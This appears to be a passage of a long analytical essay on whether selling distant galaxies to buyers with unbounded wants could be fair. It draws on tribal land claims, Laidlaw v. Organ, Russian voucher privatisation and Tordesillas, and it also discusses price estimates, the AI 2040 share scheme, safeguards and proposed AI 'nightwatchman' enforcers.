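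The test is easier for buyers to meet in another respect, because it uses values at the time of the sale. The gypsum tract also had timber, which became commercially valuable only many years later, and the Commission gave it almost no weight. By this standard, someone who pays the going rate for a galaxy does nothing wrong, even if it later proves to be worth a million times more.

But a galaxy has no market price, and the Oklahoma case shows how much depends on the valuation when there is no market. In 1890 the Sac and Fox agreed to sell the government 391,188 acres, land that had never been sold privately. The government's appraisers valued it at 40 cents an acre, and the tribe valued it at more than $7. The Commission decided it was worth no more than $1.75. The tribe had been paid $1.23, about 70 percent of that, and the Commission rejected the claim. On appeal, the Court of Claims looked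 at sales of similar land nearby and raised the value to at least $3 (*Sac and Fox Tribe of Indians of Oklahoma v. United States*, 1964). The Commission's final report says that when the Commission rejected a claim because the tribe had received more than half the value, the court consistently found a way to change the figures.

The judges also considered whether the government had forced the sale. Its negotiators had said that the tribe could sell only to the United States and would get no more than $1.25 an acre. The majority called this duress. Judge Whitaker agreed that the price was unconscionable but saw no duress, because the tribe was free to refuse. The judges disagreed mainly about the facts. The majority believed that the negotiators had told the tribe it must sell, but Whitaker knew of no evidence of this. By his reasoning, the only possible buyer of a galaxy could make a low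 final offer without forcing anyone, as long as the sellers could refuse and keep what they had, though the price could still be unconscionable.

### What a buyer may keep to himself

Under the 1946 law, a mistake by one side could be a reason to revise a treaty. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, pointed out that by then ordinary contract law could also release someone from a deal over such a mistake, even if the other side had not lied, though people often said it never did. It is still hard to say when a buyer who knows more than the seller has to speak up.

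*Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* (Krawiec and Zeiler, 2005) describes the best-known American case, *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). On the evening of February 18, 1815, a merchant named Organ was bargaining in New Orleans over 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. A British blockade had closed the port. That night three men came ashore with news that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, and one of them, the brother of Organ's business partner, told him. Early the next morning, before the news was public, Organ bought the tobacco. The price rose sharply within hours.

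Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to volunteer what he knew about outside events that affected the price. But the seller's agent had asked him whether there was any such news, and the court sent the case back for a jury to consider his reply. A buyer could therefore stay silent, but he might lose the deal if he gave a misleading answer.

Kronman explains decisions like this by how the buyer got the information. If people had to disclose facts they had spent time and effort discovering, they would have less reason to look for them. Someone who learns a fact by luck doesn't need that incentive. The theory fits Organ's case badly, because he got the news through a business connection and the whole city would have had it a few hours later.

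Krawiec and Zeiler used 466 court decisions covering more than two hundred years to test the theory that courts are more likely to require disclosure when a party learned something by chance than when it searched for it. They found no such difference. A rival theory emphasises whether both sides had equal access to the facts, but unequal access by itself made no significant difference either. Courts were significantly more likely to require disclosure when one side had learned something by chance and the other had less access to it. They were also more likely to require it for hidden defects and between parties in a relationship of trust.

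A forecast that probes will soon reach other galaxies resembles Organ's news, because both concern events that affect the price, not a defect in what is for sale. If the buyer had paid for years of research, Kronman's argument would give him a better claim to keep quiet than either Organ or the man in the drought example who bought up the village's water. But the argument is about incentives, so it supports only a reward large enough to make the research worthwhile. It would be hard to show that research into space travel requires a reward as large as 20 billion galaxies.

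The rule about trust could matter more. The Court of Claims held that the government's negotiators in Oklahoma were in a position of trust towards the tribe, and so had to meet a higher standard than an ordinary buyer. The same standard would apply to a government that looked after the people staying near Earth while bidding for their galaxies.

### Shares for a bottle of vodka

In 1992 Russia gave its citizens nearly equal claims on assets that few of them could value. Every citizen could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles and use it to buy shares in state companies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization* put the voucher's value at about $40 that October. People could also sell their vouchers, which, unlike Czech ones, did not carry the holder's name, according to Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*.

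Many recipients did not understand the vouchers. "I have no idea what this piece of paper means," a scientist at a geophysics institute said in The Moscow Times' *For a Family, What Is a Voucher Worth?*. The Independent reported that people in the Altai region of Siberia were trading vouchers for a bottle of vodka each. *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia* (Clarke, 1992) describes a notice outside a Moscow bread shop that offered 1,000 rubles for a voucher when the price on the exchanges was a little over 4,000, and passers-by had taken every slip with the phone number.

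People who sold their vouchers early on an exchange and bought food or a cow may have done as well as those who waited. According to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher*, a voucher's price reached nearly 50,000 rubles in March 1994, about 12 times the exchange price of November 1992, before falling to 20,000 by June. But inflation in late 1992 was heading above 1,000 percent a year, and at that rate prices rise elevenfold in a year.

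The people who answered the notice were worse off because they got a quarter of the exchange price. They and the buyer may have been equally ignorant about what Russian factories were worth, but he took advantage of the fact that they did not know the exchange price or could not easily get to an exchange. A seller of galaxies could avoid this loss if she could use a public market, even if nobody knew what a galaxy would eventually be worth.

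Poverty and pressure also led people to sell. *Privatization in Russia*, an encyclopedia article, says that most people sold their vouchers to survive the economic collapse, and that some managers forced employees to sell them their shares cheaply. Someone who needed the money immediately was in a much weaker position than the sellers in the cheap sale, who can refuse without hardship.

The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* reports that by 1994 the government had privatised 15,000 companies and more than 40 million Russians held shares. But control usually stayed with Communist-era managers and officials, according to Macmillan's history textbook *Economic Shock Therapy in Russia*, and a few politically connected billionaires came to own much of the economy. Critics of tradable shares in space cite this as a precedent. Cheap voucher sales explain only part of this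 outcome, because the scheme reserved just 35 percent of the shares in state companies for voucher holders. Even if no citizen had sold a voucher, most of the shares would have gone to people who bought them in other ways or got them through their jobs.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, in *Voucher privatization*, argue that a scheme like this can be politically feasible and improve economic efficiency. Its defenders could add that a bottle of vodka was better than nothing. But The Moscow Times' *The Voucher Is Merely a Beginning* describes a widespread belief that the wealth belonged to the people whose work had created it. If they already had a claim to it, a small gain over nothing did not make the terms fair. That argument does not apply to galaxies, because nobody made them.

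### A line across an unmapped ocean

Christopher Columbus returned from his first voyage to the Americas in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the lands outside Christian rule along a line in the Atlantic, with Spain taking everything to the west and Portugal everything to the east. Neither country had a map of what it was dividing, and Columbus insisted for the rest of his life that he had reached Asia. The line turned out to cut through South America, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

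Spain and Portugal do not seem to have exploited each other, since they were about equally ignorant of what lay across the ocean and each got something it wanted. The treaty instead wronged the millions of people who lived on the land and had no part in the agreement. Their complaint as third parties does not depend on how fair the terms were to the two countries, so even an equal split would not have answered it. The nonworseness claim does not justify the treaty either, because the treaty harmed people outside it.

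A galaxy deal would repeat this wrong if the galaxies had inhabitants, or if a few powerful groups on Earth divided them without asking everyone else. Excluding inhabited galaxies would partly solve the first problem. Spain and Portugal made a similar exception, but only for territory under a Christian ruler.

### Deals that never reached a court

These cases are a poor guide to how often such deals go wrong, because people remember and study the ones that caused lasting grievances. Even claims that reached a hearing often failed. Of the first 25 cases the Indian Claims Commission closed, two led to awards, nine were dismissed, and the tribes withdrew the other 14. The Commission also denied recovery for the 1818 cession of 43.5 million acres at issue in *Quapaw Tribe of Indians v. United States*.

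The record is also missing many unfair deals. From 1863 to 1881 American law kept tribes out of the Court of Claims, and after that each tribe needed a special act of Congress to sue there. By 1946 tribes had filed almost 200 claims and won 29 awards, and the court had dismissed most of the rest on technicalities. In New Zealand, Ngāi Tahu's *Claim History* says the government passed laws to stop the courts from ruling on the tribe's case in 1868. The Waitangi Tribunal thought the laws' main purpose was to correct a technical error, but agreed that it was reprehensible to deny the tribe a hearing. At least a dozen inquiries, courts and tribunals had considered the claim by the time the Tribunal reported in 1991.

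The most useful comparison for the galaxy deal would be a sale by people who knew exactly what they were giving up and did not want to keep it. None of the cases here clearly fits that description. Ngāi Tahu wanted to keep far more land than they could, and many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed the money. Sales by contented owners could be common and still almost never appear in court or tribunal records, because those sellers have no reason to bring a claim.

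## Price estimates and proposals for tradable shares in space

A few people have tried to estimate what a galaxy would cost, although no galaxy has ever been sold. A 2026 plan would give everyone shares in space that they could sell.

### What a galaxy might cost

Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, guessed in 2026 that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. He did not hold this view strongly. His upper figure comes from the world's total assets, which he puts at about $500 trillion. If the 20 billion galaxies within reach were together worth as much as everything people own now, each would cost

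$500 trillion / 20 billion = $25,000

Counting only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest gives a price of $13,000 per galaxy. Kwa's prices refer to money invested now and left to grow until the auction. The economy might be millions of times larger by then, and a galaxy might cost billions of dollars. But $25,000 invested today would still be one part in 20 billion of the world's wealth if it grew as fast as everyone else's money. A person of average wealth, about $60,000, could buy roughly two and a half galaxies.

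*If the stars were given out today* reaches a similar figure by dividing the stars in proportion to people's wealth. With $450 trillion of wealth in 2022, one dollar gets 4.4 million stars, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars comes to about $22,500. The same calculation for the Milky Way alone gives one star for every $4,500. Most people would get far less than the average:

| Wealth | Who is in the group | Galaxies each | Stars each, if only the Milky Way is divided |
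|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% of people | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 | 400 |
| Over $50 billion | 26 people | about 5 million | about 25 million |

The last column matters most for people who want to stay near Earth. An equal division of the Milky Way would give everyone about 12 stars, but if wealth decided who got them, four people in ten could not afford one.

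### What a low price would mean

Kwa's lower figure rests on a guess about politics. If galaxies sold for less than about one percent of world assets in total, or $250 each, he expects that whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the auction manifestly unfair and reverse the trades or shoot down the owners' probes. Kwa does not know whether anyone could shoot them down, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn that an aggressor had conquered a neighbour.

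The risk of reversal is an odd basis for a price floor, because it lowers what people will bid. Someone who would pay $25,000 for a galaxy he was sure to keep would pay only $250 if he saw a 99 percent chance of losing it. Offering more makes sense only if a higher price makes the purchase safer, and one bidder among millions cannot make the whole auction look fair. The bidders would have to agree to pay more, or the auctioneer would have to set a minimum. Kwa later argued, more plausibly, that a price below $250 would mean either that almost nobody wants galaxies or that bidders expect a reversal.

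A low price could also mean that the buyers are poor. Bidders cannot pay more than they own. If the people who want galaxies hold a fraction w of the world's assets and spend everything, the price in an auction of all 20 billion is

w × $25,000

When w is one percent, this is $250, the same as Kwa's floor. A later government could not tell from the price alone whether the buyers had cheated anyone or just had little to offer.

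Nardo's example with two regions illustrates how weak Kwa's floor is. If the nearby region stands for all the world's present assets and the distant region for the 20 billion galaxies, the Earth-loving side's reservation price is $250 a galaxy, the cheap sale pays $300, and the competitive price is $25,000. The close match with Kwa's range is a coincidence, but a sale above his floor could still give the sellers almost none of the surplus. Under the rule that American judges applied to tribal land, less than half the true value was too little, which would put the minimum at $12,500.

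### Doubts about the estimate

Kwa's figures work only for people whose savings grow as fast as the average, and he names slower growth as the main way his conclusion could fail. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander describes an argument that everyone's savings will grow at about the same rate. The argument is that once AI does all the work, including starting companies, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice and earn about the same return, so the distribution of wealth will stay roughly as it was.

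*Dos Capital* examines a scenario from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that has the opposite result. The scenario assumes that wealthier investors have access to better investments, and that governments do little to redistribute wealth and respect property claims of any size. Inequality then grows without limit, and the people who invest best for the long term end up owning galaxies.

Small differences in returns would matter a great deal in a fast-growing economy. Suppose the average fortune multiplies by two and a half each year, while yours only doubles. After ten years, your share of the world's wealth is about a ninth of what it was, and savings that would have bought two and a half galaxies at the start buy about a quarter of one.

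Other critics doubt that present wealth will matter in the future. One argued that no investment can go unmanaged for long, and that the wealth ends up with the managers or with revolutionaries. Another said that capital earns a return today because production needs it, and that the returns would stop if a tiny factory and the right instructions could make almost anything. Someone replied that whoever controls more matter and energy in the solar system will still have more military power. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy galaxies.

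The price would also vary with distance. By the time a probe reaches the farther galaxies, nothing can travel from there back to Earth. Kwa thinks galaxies that can still exchange messages with the rest of civilisation might cost more than those that can't.

Even people with scope-sensitive values may not be eager to buy yet. One of them estimated that a millionth of the reachable universe would cost about $20 million invested now, or $1,000 a galaxy. This person mostly agreed with Kwa but thought altruists could do a hundred times more good by donating the money. If most potential buyers think so, a market that opened soon would have few bidders, and early sellers would get low prices.

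### A share for everyone

Kwa imagines an auction, whereas in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* everyone first receives a claim to part of the universe and then trades. The group, which forecasts AI development, published this scenario in July 2026 to recommend how governments should act. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The division of space comes in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept it out of the main text because auctions of galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

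People could freely sell their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement considers making them wait before selling, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests releasing a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. Another idea is to reserve a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. Owners could not practise slavery or torture, although the supplement says that defining these precisely might take a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project told a critic that AI systems should mostly settle such questions, and that it wrote out the details to make the scenario concrete.

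Equal claims avoid an objection to another kind of tradable share. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that the public should be able to buy stock in a company that builds AI as capable as people. One commenter had declined to invest in the AI company Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he did not want to encourage dangerous research. By the time he commented, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. He found it hard to accept a plan that might give founders and early investors extra ownership of the universe. Under such a plan, people who stayed out for moral reasons would have less to trade with than people without such scruples.

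The tenth reserved in *AI 2040*, two billion galaxies, would reward the commenter's kind of restraint, but it might not change many people's behaviour. If a tenth of humanity qualified and divided the galaxies equally, each person would get two and a half. That would double an ordinary person's share but be negligible to someone who could buy five million. The reserve would also give people a reason to feign altruism, just as moral trade can give them a reason to feign bad intentions.

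Equal claims would also give land to people whose plans others find repugnant. Forum user UmamiCuboid objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, and thought rules against slavery and torture were far from enough. A defender of the scheme replied that live-and-let-live agreements have worked better than religious wars, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change their beliefs within a few thousand years. Wei Dai was less hopeful, because believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful. If claims could be sold freely, outsiders could buy these groups out, but the most committed believers would presumably be the least willing to sell.

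### Would the holders sell?

The scheme produces something like the galaxy deal only if people with modest wants sell to people with large ones. UmamiCuboid doubts that many such sales would happen. Each person would receive about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and all the money on Earth might not be enough to buy out more than a small minority. People who care only mildly about space might still keep their claims. Some might like the idea that new beings in their part of the universe would worship them.

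The argument depends on the price holders ask. Suppose each of eight billion people wants ten times the average person's wealth for a claim, or about $600,000 today. Buying every claim would cost around $5,000 trillion, ten times what the world owns, so buyers who spent everything could get only a tenth of the claims. But if holders are as indifferent as the Earth-loving side in Nardo's example, they will accept anything over $250 a galaxy. Buyers could then afford all 20 billion galaxies with one percent of the world's assets.

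If few people sell, a small group will not end up owning almost everything. But those who do sell could still get a bad price. They would mostly be people who urgently need money, do not understand what they hold, or care very little about it. In Russia, people in the first two groups sold their vouchers cheaply.

### Years of life

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 reply, denies that people's wants can be as modest as the galaxy deal requires. The critic accepts that luxuries bring quickly diminishing returns, since a second mansion adds much less than the first. But a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and people can use energy to live longer. The critic concludes that a person with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AI arrived.

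This is a strong claim, because it would give nearly everyone linear values. The physics seems roughly right. Fusing the hydrogen in 100 billion stars like the Sun would release about 10^56 joules, and a human body uses about three billion joules a year. One galaxy could therefore support one person for more than 10^46 years, and a thousand galaxies for more than 10^49 years, if anybody found a way to store the energy for so long.

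But even if the number of years is proportional to energy, their value is proportional only for someone who cares as much about the last year as about the first. A person might instead have the bounded value function r/(r + s), where r is now years of life and s is a billion years, the amount that would take her halfway to her ideal. One galaxy would bring her within one part in 10^36 of that ideal, so the other 999 would be worth practically nothing to her. A commenter on the reply suggested that some people will choose to stay unenhanced for a million years, and that this might be the best choice for them.

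Others may really want every year they can get, and may never have considered that a galaxy could give them those years. Like Nora, they would ask for more if the buyer told them what they were selling.

The argument has more force when someone would be left with very little. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander says that ordinary people would be fine even if a few oligarchs took everything. He reasons that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst outcome would be owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Earth's Moon has less than a billion-billionth of the mass of the Milky Way's stars. By the critic's measure, the gap between owning a moon and owning a galaxy is therefore far larger than the gap between owning one galaxy and owning a thousand. The moon's owner would also depend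 on someone else's generosity.

The critic adds that rich countries still have poor people who die from untreated illness or homelessness, although famine no longer kills them. A permanent underclass could likewise be rich by 2026 standards and still have problems that more resources would solve. Even before any galaxies are traded, people who expect wealth to be frozen when advanced AI arrives will take reckless risks to get rich first and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The critic acknowledges that the AI Futures Project saw a similar problem with dividing space according to bargaining power.

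Both sides of this dispute assume that politicians will not redistribute wealth on a large scale. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people now defend inequality as a reward for work, or tolerate it because they hope to become rich, and that neither reason would hold once AI did all the work.

### Comparing the safeguards

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes two remedies. One is to make shares in space inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. The other is to leave most of space unallocated for now and assign it in later rounds. These and the milder safeguards correct different faults:

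| Safeguard | Fault it would correct | Good trades it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Sellers don't know what they are giving up | Few, mainly deals that pay only if the buyer can keep a discovery secret |
| Waiting period | Haste, and changes of mind that come early | Sales by people who need money now |
| Price floor | A price far below the competitive one | Sales to buyers who cannot afford the minimum |
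| Staged release | Early mistakes in dividing resources | Sales of anything not yet released |
| Inalienability | Cheap sales, later regret and concentrated ownership | All sales |

Disclosure costs the least, but it would not be enough in the cheap sale. A single buyer could explain everything, including the most he would be willing to pay, and still offer 0.6 percent of the nearby region. The sellers might hold out for more, like the informed players who bargained over lottery tickets, but they would risk getting no deal.

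Almost no galaxies would be lost during a waiting period, but buyers could evade it by signing contracts now for sales that take effect when it ends, so the rule would have to cover promises to sell as well. Waiting hurts people in urgent need the most. They are also the most likely to accept a terrible price, so the rule protects them only if they can get help some other way.

A price floor prevents the cheap sale, where the buyers could pay a fair price and still gain almost as much. It helps sellers less when buyers are poor. Suppose the buyers own a tenth of the world's assets and a tenth of the galaxies, and are willing to spend everything. Without a floor, they could buy the other 18 billion galaxies for about $2,800 each. With a floor of $12,500, they could afford only four billion. The sellers would receive $50 trillion in total either way, but with the floor they would keep 14 billion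 galaxies they didn't want. A floor therefore makes sense when a few rich buyers are holding the price down, but much less when the price is low because buyers have little to offer.

Staged release lets people correct a bad division before they have handed out everything. *Carving Up the Future* also urges caution, advising people to first agree to rule out a few outcomes that nearly everyone opposes, such as immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. It tells readers, presumably as a joke, not to settle for less than three galaxies, slightly more than an equal share.

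If the gaps in the *AI 2040* schedule kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would not be allocated for ten billion years, and by then most of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach. The critic's version would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and each further shell of 1,000 light years later. The first shell covers only a small part of the Milky Way, so almost nothing would be final at the start. But decisions made on Earth can't reach probes faster than light, so for a distant shell, people would have to decide before the probes left, or the probes would have to wait for instructions.

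One commenter also warned that people could manipulate later rounds by copying themselves, or by raising large numbers of loyal descendants, to claim more. The critic would count copies as one person and treat forced loyalty as a violation of the descendants' rights. Early winners might have an advantage even without cheating. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that the solar system offers perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough for one country to outgrow and dominate the rest. If the first round gave most of that energy to one group, others might be allowed to take part in later rounds but have little chance of competing.

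Inalienability is the only one of these safeguards that would certainly stop buyers from accumulating galaxies by purchase, but it would also prevent the most worthwhile trades. It would block even the trade in Nardo's example that gives each side the whole region it prefers, and an environmentalist could not buy a neighbour's galaxy to keep it empty. The critic answers that the law already stops people from selling themselves into slavery, selling their organs or signing away most pension rights. These rules protect things people need in order to live or be free, which is a good reason to protect someone's only home but a weak reason to make her keep a galaxy she will never use.

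Most owners could not mine their galaxies and send the output to Earth, although the critic expects nearly everyone to find at least that use for one. A round trip covers twice the distance, so at the speed of light it can reach only half as far as a one-way journey. That leaves an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. The owners of the other 17.5 billion could never bring anything back. They could leave their galaxies empty or let someone else build there, and if they charged for that, it would closely resemble the leases that the critic wants to ban.

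A narrower rule would keep most of the protection by giving everyone an inalienable share of the Milky Way, about 12 stars each, and letting them sell their distant galaxies. Twelve stars hold enough energy to support one person for more than 10^36 years, which should satisfy anyone whose desire for a long life has a reasonable limit. The rule would stop some harmless trades, such as a utilitarian swapping 12 nearby stars for another distant galaxy, and it wouldn't raise the price of the galaxies that people sold. But nobody could lose their home through a bad bargain, and sellers with a guaranteed home could more easily turn down a low offer.

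## Whether the deal would bind later generations and stay enforceable

A guaranteed home near Earth protects the sellers only while the guarantee holds and their wants stay modest, and both would have to last far longer than any treaty has.

### Modest wants that grow

A deal made now would fix the terms before wealth or reflection made the sellers want more. Forethought raised this timing problem.

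Economists call a utility function quasilinear when it is a straight line in one good and curved in the others. Imagine sellers who want comforts, which soon satisfy them, and who also have a faint wish for a project that never would, such as creating more happy lives. If c is the share of all resources that they spend on comforts and g is the share they spend on the project, their utility might be

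U = 1 − e^(−100c) + k·g

Suppose k is 0.1, so that spending the whole universe on the project would add a tenth as much utility as complete comfort. Until the sellers have about 7 percent of everything, each extra unit adds more utility when spent on comforts, so they spend nothing on the project.

If the sellers bargain now with a linear party, and both get nothing if the talks fail, Nash's rule gives the sellers 4.6 percent. The bounded party in the single-stock example got the same share, so the sellers' wish for the project has no effect on the bargain. Suppose instead that both sides grow rich first, and each holds 7 percent that it will keep even if the talks fail. The sellers then have all the comforts they want and would put any further resources into the project, so their utility is linear from there on, like the other party's. Nash's rule splits the remaining 86 percent equally,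 and the sellers end up with half of everything.

They get almost 11 times as much by waiting, although their values never changed. But by their own measure the early bargain is only slightly worse, with a utility of 0.99 instead of 1.04. They would have a much stronger complaint if reflection made them care more about the project. If k rises from 0.1 to 10 after they sign, their 4.6 percent gets them only 11 percent of the way to the best they could have had, down from 91 percent. If they had bargained from nothing with their new values, Nash's rule would have given them 47 percent.

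It is hard to say how many people would change like this. Forethought notes that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion. Wealth has not made them very altruistic so far, but this doesn't show whether their other wants level off. Forethought also guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear wants as in the whole population. If nearly all altruists have linear wants, that implies about one person in ten would have such wants when the bargaining took place. Most sellers might therefore stay easy to satisfy.

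*Stratified Utopia* describes some less obvious ways people's wants could grow. People might tell a superintelligent assistant to make them as much money as possible, and the assistant would compete for galaxies its owner never cared about. Competition could also favour people who plan for the distant future, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued, until few others have any influence. Nardo is less worried about rivalry for status, because people show off with expensive things rather than large amounts of matter, and scarce land near Earth would probably cost far more than an equal mass elsewhere. Some attachments may also resist change. For example, a parent who loves her family might refuse any reflection that could weaken that love.

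### Heirs who never signed

Even if the sellers never change their minds, their children might. One participant in the discussion of Nardo's forum note pointed out that people do not pass on their views perfectly. Descendants who came to care about the stars could feel trapped in a deal their ancestors had been happy with.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal for an AI system that would keep the peace between countries, offers the analogy of a hypothetical treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. It argues that this treaty would be illegitimate today, because the governments of 1700 did not speak for later people and did not realise how much they were giving up. With better information, governments could understand what they were giving up, but they still would not speak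 for later people.

One commenter thought the worry was unnecessary, since everyone would now ignore such a treaty. Spain and Portugal often renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, and most other countries ignored it. But heirs may not always be able to ignore what their ancestors signed. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how AI could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely. The people who wrote the text would train an AI system with the goal of enforcing it, give the system control of the police and military machines, and store copies of the system in several places. They could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Two countries could share such a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

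Defenders of the deal can reply that every division of property binds people who never agreed to it. If the Earth-loving side kept half the galaxies, children born on the other side would inherit half as much. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the first owners of star systems could in principle hold them forever if defence is much easier than attack. Even if people later sold or gave away some systems, the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. Refusing to divide anything would also bind later people, because more galaxies become unreachable every year.

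This reply shows that the heirs' lack of consent is not enough to condemn the deal. But some divisions leave heirs more choices than others. An heir who doesn't want her galaxy can sell it or leave it alone, but one who wants a galaxy and inherits none has to persuade an owner to part with it. The price also matters to heirs, who in Nardo's example inherit the entire nearby region after the full trade but barely half of it after the cheap sale.

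A second defence is that the deal would change who has children and when, so most of the heirs would not exist if their ancestors had refused. The buyers therefore seem to have harmed no heir whose life is worth living. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. But few people accept the same argument as an excuse for a generation that ruined the soil for its descendants.

Heirs might also have no complaint because someone chose their preferences. Forethought expects that parents will eventually be able to choose their children's preferences, and that the subjects of a future dictatorship might support it because their rulers designed them to. A community near Earth could likewise raise children who would never want a second galaxy. Their contentment wouldn't show that the terms were fair, just as the subjects' loyalty wouldn't show that they were governed well. If people stop dying,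 many of those bound by the deal will be the people who signed it. They will have consented, but they could come to regret it over their very long lives.

### Ways out for later generations

The participant who raised the problem of descendants also suggested a remedy. Children of the people in distant galaxies could move back if they obeyed the rules that keep life near Earth the way its residents like it. Some territory would be reserved for any of the Earth-dwellers' children who wanted to found a colony.

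Reserving one galaxy in a thousand for the heirs would set aside 20 million galaxies and reduce what linear buyers get by only a tenth of one percent of their ideal. The reserve should consist of galaxies close to the Milky Way, because about a sixth of the reachable volume would be lost if the heirs waited a billion years before leaving. A right to move into the buyers' galaxies would be worth less than a reserve, since the heirs would arrive owning nothing.

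Migration back to the Milky Way could overwhelm the sellers. About 2.5 billion galaxies are close enough for a round trip at the speed of light. If each held as many people as the Milky Way, and one in a thousand of those people came back, newcomers would outnumber residents by 2.5 million to one. A right to return would therefore need a quota as well as rules of conduct.

Being able to leave matters most to people whose wishes don't fit the place where they were born. A reader asked Nardo whether anyone who wanted to live forever or have a mechanical body would have to leave Earth, and he thought this was a plausible bargain. He proposes moving people outward when they die if they would endorse it on reflection, which exempts anyone who believes that death should be final. He also suggests copying people during their lives, so that one copy stays and another leaves.

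This plan conflicts with his firewalls, which keep people in the inner regions from learning what lies further out. They can't ask to leave for a place they have never heard of, so somebody else has to judge what they would want if they knew about it. That judgement relies on the kind of idealised preferences that Nardo distrusts in his forum note. A person who would have chosen at 20 to live among the stars also has to wait until she dies, unless the authorities copy her first. Telling all adults about the outer regions would give them a real choice, but it would also take away some of the innocence the firewalls are meant to protect.

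Later generations could also get a chance to renegotiate. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions expire unless people reauthorise them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

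A galaxy deal could include a similar clause, but the buyers may have consumed the galaxies by the time the heirs want to reopen the deal, and the buyers will have less and less reason to renegotiate. A reader of Forethought's work on space suggested gaining experience before anybody leaves the solar system. People would increase their resources tenfold, look at what went wrong, and repeat the process, using all the energy of the Sun after roughly nine steps. Like a waiting period, this would give people time to discover new wants while they still had something to bargain with.

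### Selling security along with galaxies

Sellers who give up almost every galaxy may also give up the means to defend the one they keep. Another participant in the forum discussion described a scenario in which the two sides make their deal when resources are plentiful and they are about equally strong. The buyers expand until resources run short, and by then the sellers have almost no power compared with them. The buyers might not need to invade to take the remaining galaxy. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argued that great inequality tends to grow, partly because the rich can pay for laws that take more from the poor.

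The buyers would have little reason to attack out of greed alone. If they valued resources linearly, one more galaxy would add only about one part in 20 billion to what they had, so an invasion would be worthwhile only if it used less than a galaxy's worth of resources. The defenders could use nearly that much to resist. But the buyers might also attack because they feared the people in the Milky Way or wanted to stop something happening there, and then the galaxy's value would not limit the resources they put into the attack.

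The sellers can allow for this danger in the price. Let p be their chance of keeping their territory if they refuse the deal, and q their chance of keeping it if they accept. Assume that they otherwise lose everything. In Nardo's example, the full trade benefits the sellers only if

100q > 50.5p

They should therefore accept it as long as q is more than about half of p, even if it makes them considerably less safe. They should accept the cheap sale only if 50.6q > 50.5p. If they would be completely safe without a deal, a 0.2 percent chance that the sale leads to conquest would make it a mistake.

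### An enforcer on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed a way to keep such promises across space. Governments on Earth usually deter crime by punishing it afterwards, but news travels too slowly between galaxies for this to work, and each neighbour would rather improve its own defences than pay for a distant war. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler, who notes that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, the time a ship needed to sail from England to Australia. A message from the Andromeda galaxy would take about ten million times as long.

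Cheating would also be hard to detect. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to produce pleasure, which Andy in Andromeda values. In return, Andy agrees to run computer copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running Earl might look like computers producing pleasure. Even if Earl eventually learns that Andy never ran the copies, he will by then have kept his side of the bargain for two million years.

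Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI with a narrow set of duties. The name comes from Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people's rights. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would stop theft of other people's territory, attempts to destroy the universe, and the creation of suffering on an enormous scale. Two parties could also ask it to enforce a contract between them. The first nightwatchmen would have to leave with or before the first capable probes, because a settler with a head start might outrun or overpower them.

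This would remove much of the danger in a galaxy deal. The sellers would not need to match the buyers' strength, because each of the buyers' colonies would contain something able to stop an attack before it began. Contracts could also include the inspections or limits on use that some sellers would demand.

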